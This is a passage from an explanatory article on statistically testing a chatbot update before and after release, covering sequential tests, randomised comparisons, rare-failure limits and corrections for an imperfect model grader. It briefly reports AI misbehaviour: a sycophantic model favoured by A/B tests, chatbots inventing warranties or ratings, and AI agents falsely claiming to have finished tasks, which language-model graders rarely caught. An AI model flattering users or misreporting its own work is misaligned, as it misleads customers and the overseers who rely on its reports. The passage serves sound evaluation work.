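A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a set limit, however often anyone checks the results. Lindon and colleagues' test raised no false alarms in the same simulations. In a real canary release, it took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. In another, it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. Netflix's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

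A sequential test, which lets analysts check the results at any time, needs more data than a single planned test. By their formulas, its margin of error at 5,000 observations per group is about 1.9 times as large, so the same precision takes nearly four times as much data. Netflix can collect that much because its devices automatically report every successful start. When a shop's chatbot makes up a warranty, nothing reports the error automatically, and the shop has to wait until someone judges the conversation.

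Developers also need a rule for ending the test when nothing is wrong. In the method from Lindon and colleagues, developers choose the largest difference they would consider harmless, and the test ends once it can rule out anything larger.

### Comparing the whole experience

In a randomised comparison, the shop could assign half its customers to each chatbot. Each group would have 1,000 conversations a day, enough to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% in about eight days. Unlike a shadow run, the comparison includes what happens after the first reply, such as whether customers write again or return the router.

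The shop should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one of the chatbots, since a customer who met both in one conversation would belong to neither group. But a customer who has one failed conversation tends to be more likely to have others. If each customer had five conversations and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the shop would need 1.8 times as many conversations, or about 13,900 per group.

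If the shop only needs to detect a small difference in the quality of replies, a shadow run needs fewer messages than separate groups, because both chatbots answer the same messages. Suppose the newer chatbot fixes 0.5% of replies and breaks 1%. The shop could detect this with about 4,700 messages in a shadow run, while separate groups would need 7,700 each.

Random assignment removes many sources of error, but it can't correct a badly chosen outcome, as OpenAI found when its A/B tests favoured a sycophantic model. Hospitals and companies may also be less likely to publish trials that failed. So although Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials reported positive results for their main outcome, this doesn't mean that 81% of clinical AI systems work.

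### What remains invisible after full release

Some failures are too rare for a comparison of this size to measure. If a failure has probability $p$ in each independent case, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$. With no failures in 3,000 cases, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million conversations, it would need about 30 million conversations without a failure. At 2,000 a day, that would take about 41 years, and someone would have to check every conversation.

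After full release, there is also no group on the old chatbot for comparison. If complaints rise in December, the cause could be the new chatbot or the many people setting up new routers for Christmas.

A successful system can appear to get worse. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research on medical models whose warnings prompt treatment. If the treatment prevents the predicted illness, the warning looks like a false alarm. Retraining the model on such records could teach it to stop giving useful warnings. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records for evidence on clinical AI after development and included only 18 studies. Few of these monitored live systems, so hospitals have little research to guide them on this problem.

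### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The sample sizes above assume that every label is correct, but the shop would probably have a model grade most conversations. If the grader flags a share $q$ of them, the true failure rate is

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity and flags 3% of conversations, the true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 conversations, the grader would flag about 102 of the 128 failures and about 197 conversations without failures.

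When failures are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 97.5%, the same flag rate would imply a failure rate of 0.6%, and at 98.5% it would imply 1.9%. People would have to check about 3,000 successful conversations to know the specificity to within half a percentage point.

The correction is useless if the grader is poor enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well graders detect AI agents' false claims to have finished a task. When the best language-model grader flagged 10% of the agents' records, it found 13% of the false claims, compared with about 10% for random flagging. A small detector trained for the purpose found 72% at the same flag rate, though half of its flags were wrong.

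Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large machine-graded set with a small random sample that people have also labelled. One version of the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate people find, $\bar f$ is the grader's flag rate, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the grader. Suppose people find failures in 1.5% of a sample of 2,000 conversations. The grader flags 3.4% of that sample but only 3.0% of all conversations, which suggests the sample happened to contain a higher share of bad conversations. With $\lambda$ at 0.35, the estimate falls from 1.5% to about 1.4%. Even if the grader is badly biased, its bias appears in both flag rates and cancels out.

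The gain depends on the grader's accuracy. With the sensitivity and specificity above and a true failure rate of 1.3%, the best choice of $\lambda$ is about 0.35, which makes 2,000 human labels equivalent to about 2,700 without the grader. Setting $\lambda$ to 1, as the simplest version of the method does, would make them equivalent to only about 1,200, so the shop would do better to ignore the grader. If the specificity were 99.8%, the same 2,000 labels would be equivalent to about 6,000.

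The grader can also help choose which conversations people should label. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses it to choose conversations and to correct the estimate. Its method tests whether an update has made a model better, worse or no different within a chosen tolerance, and limits the chance of a wrong decision however often developers check the results.

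A grader can change too, and a fixed labelled benchmark is almost ideal for detecting this. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of human-labelled conversations and regularly having the current grader score them again. The conversations and labels never change, so any shift in the scores must come from the grader. With such a set, Rohlfs and colleagues could have quickly found that the sudden drop in MagicSchool's factual-accuracy scores came from the upgraded grader.

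### The router shop's procedure

The shop starts with its benchmark, where the newer chatbot gets 6% wrong and the current one gets 10% wrong. That result is only enough to move the newer chatbot to the next stage. The shop also runs a regression set and a set of constructed dangerous cases, such as a customer who asks how to open a power supply that is still plugged in. The shop stops the release if the chatbot gives even one dangerous answer, but accepts a few new mistakes on the regression set because almost any retrained model makes some.

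A week-long shadow run then covers 14,000 conversations. Reviewers label a random sample without knowing which chatbot wrote each reply, and record what kind of question the customer asked. They find that about 95% of questions are clean, the kind on which the newer chatbot does slightly worse. The shop now has reason to doubt that the four-point lead on the benchmark will carry over to its customers. It still runs a three-day canary release to check for crashes and large rises in failures.

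The next stage is a two-week randomised comparison with 14,000 conversations per group. Reviewers label 2,000 in each group, and an accurate grader makes the estimate at least as precise as one from 6,000 labels. Suppose the newer chatbot fails 3.3% of the time and the current one 3.0%. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the newer chatbot could be anywhere from 0.3 points better to 0.9 points worse. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 points would take about 53,000 correctly labelled conversations per group, or nearly two months of traffic.

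The shop should therefore have decided beforehand what result it would accept. For example, it could accept any rise certainly below one point, as long as false-premise failures become rarer. That rule could be sensible if an invented ten-year warranty does far more harm than a confusing setup instruction. If all failures do about the same harm, the shop has no good reason to switch yet and would do better to improve the newer chatbot's answers to clean questions.

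After a release, reviewers label 200 random conversations a week. The shop uses half of them to find and repair problems. If customers are asking about a returns policy that changed yesterday, some of their questions go into the training data and others into the benchmark, once someone has checked the right answers. The Good-Turing method gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Wu's checker grew in a similar way. In August 2026, its user noticed that a digest contained an invented credibility rating, and Wu responded the same day by adding a sixth rule.

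The developers don't see the other half until they have finished the next version. Once they have used a conversation to repair the chatbot, they can use it to check whether the repair worked, but no longer to estimate how often customers meet failures. The CLINC150 case study had no such reserve, because it tested on failures whose corrections had been used in training. The shop should also score the old and new parts of its benchmark separately. Otherwise the overall score could fall just because the test has become harder.

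### Objections to testing on users

Early users may differ from later ones. Staff and volunteers are often patient and know the product well, so the shop should choose its canary customers at random. Even then, three weekdays will miss people who set up routers only at weekends. A few heavy users can also dominate a small group, as they did in the WhatsApp log.

Customers may also be harmed before anyone detects the failure, and a small canary only partly helps. Suppose reviewers read one conversation in 20 and always recognise dangerous advice. On average, 20 customers will have received it by the time a reviewer finds a case, whether the canary covers 5% of customers or all of them. A smaller canary spreads those 20 cases over a longer period, which gives customers more time to complain and the shop more time to react, but the advice is still unsafe to test on people.

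Customers also adapt to a new chatbot. They may experiment with it in the first week and then learn to phrase questions in ways that suit it. The shop can keep a random 5% of customers on the old chatbot for a few months and compare them with an equal number on the new one. If each group has 100 conversations a day, it will reach 7,700 in 11 weeks. Keeping customers on the old chatbot wouldn't be acceptable if it had a serious fault.

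Privacy rules can leave some conversations unread, and the failure rate in those can't be calculated from the rest. Suppose 30% of customers refuse to let anyone read their conversations, and the chatbot fails 3% of the time with the other customers. Without further assumptions, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.1% to 32.1%. The shop can narrow this range by checking whether both groups return routers equally often, if its privacy rules allow such a count.

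Testing for severe and rare failures still requires constructed cases, but real traffic can make those cases more informative. Suppose a search of the logs finds that one conversation in 20,000 involves opening a power supply. The shop writes 300 such conversations, and the chatbot answers all of them safely, so it probably gives dangerous advice in less than 1% of them. Multiplying the two figures puts dangerous advice about opening a power supply at less than about one in 2 million of all conversations. Establishing that by watching customers would take more than eight years. The calculation assumes that the conversations the shop wrote are as difficult as real ones. About three real cases occur each month, so the shop can check each of them by hand and add the hardest to the test.
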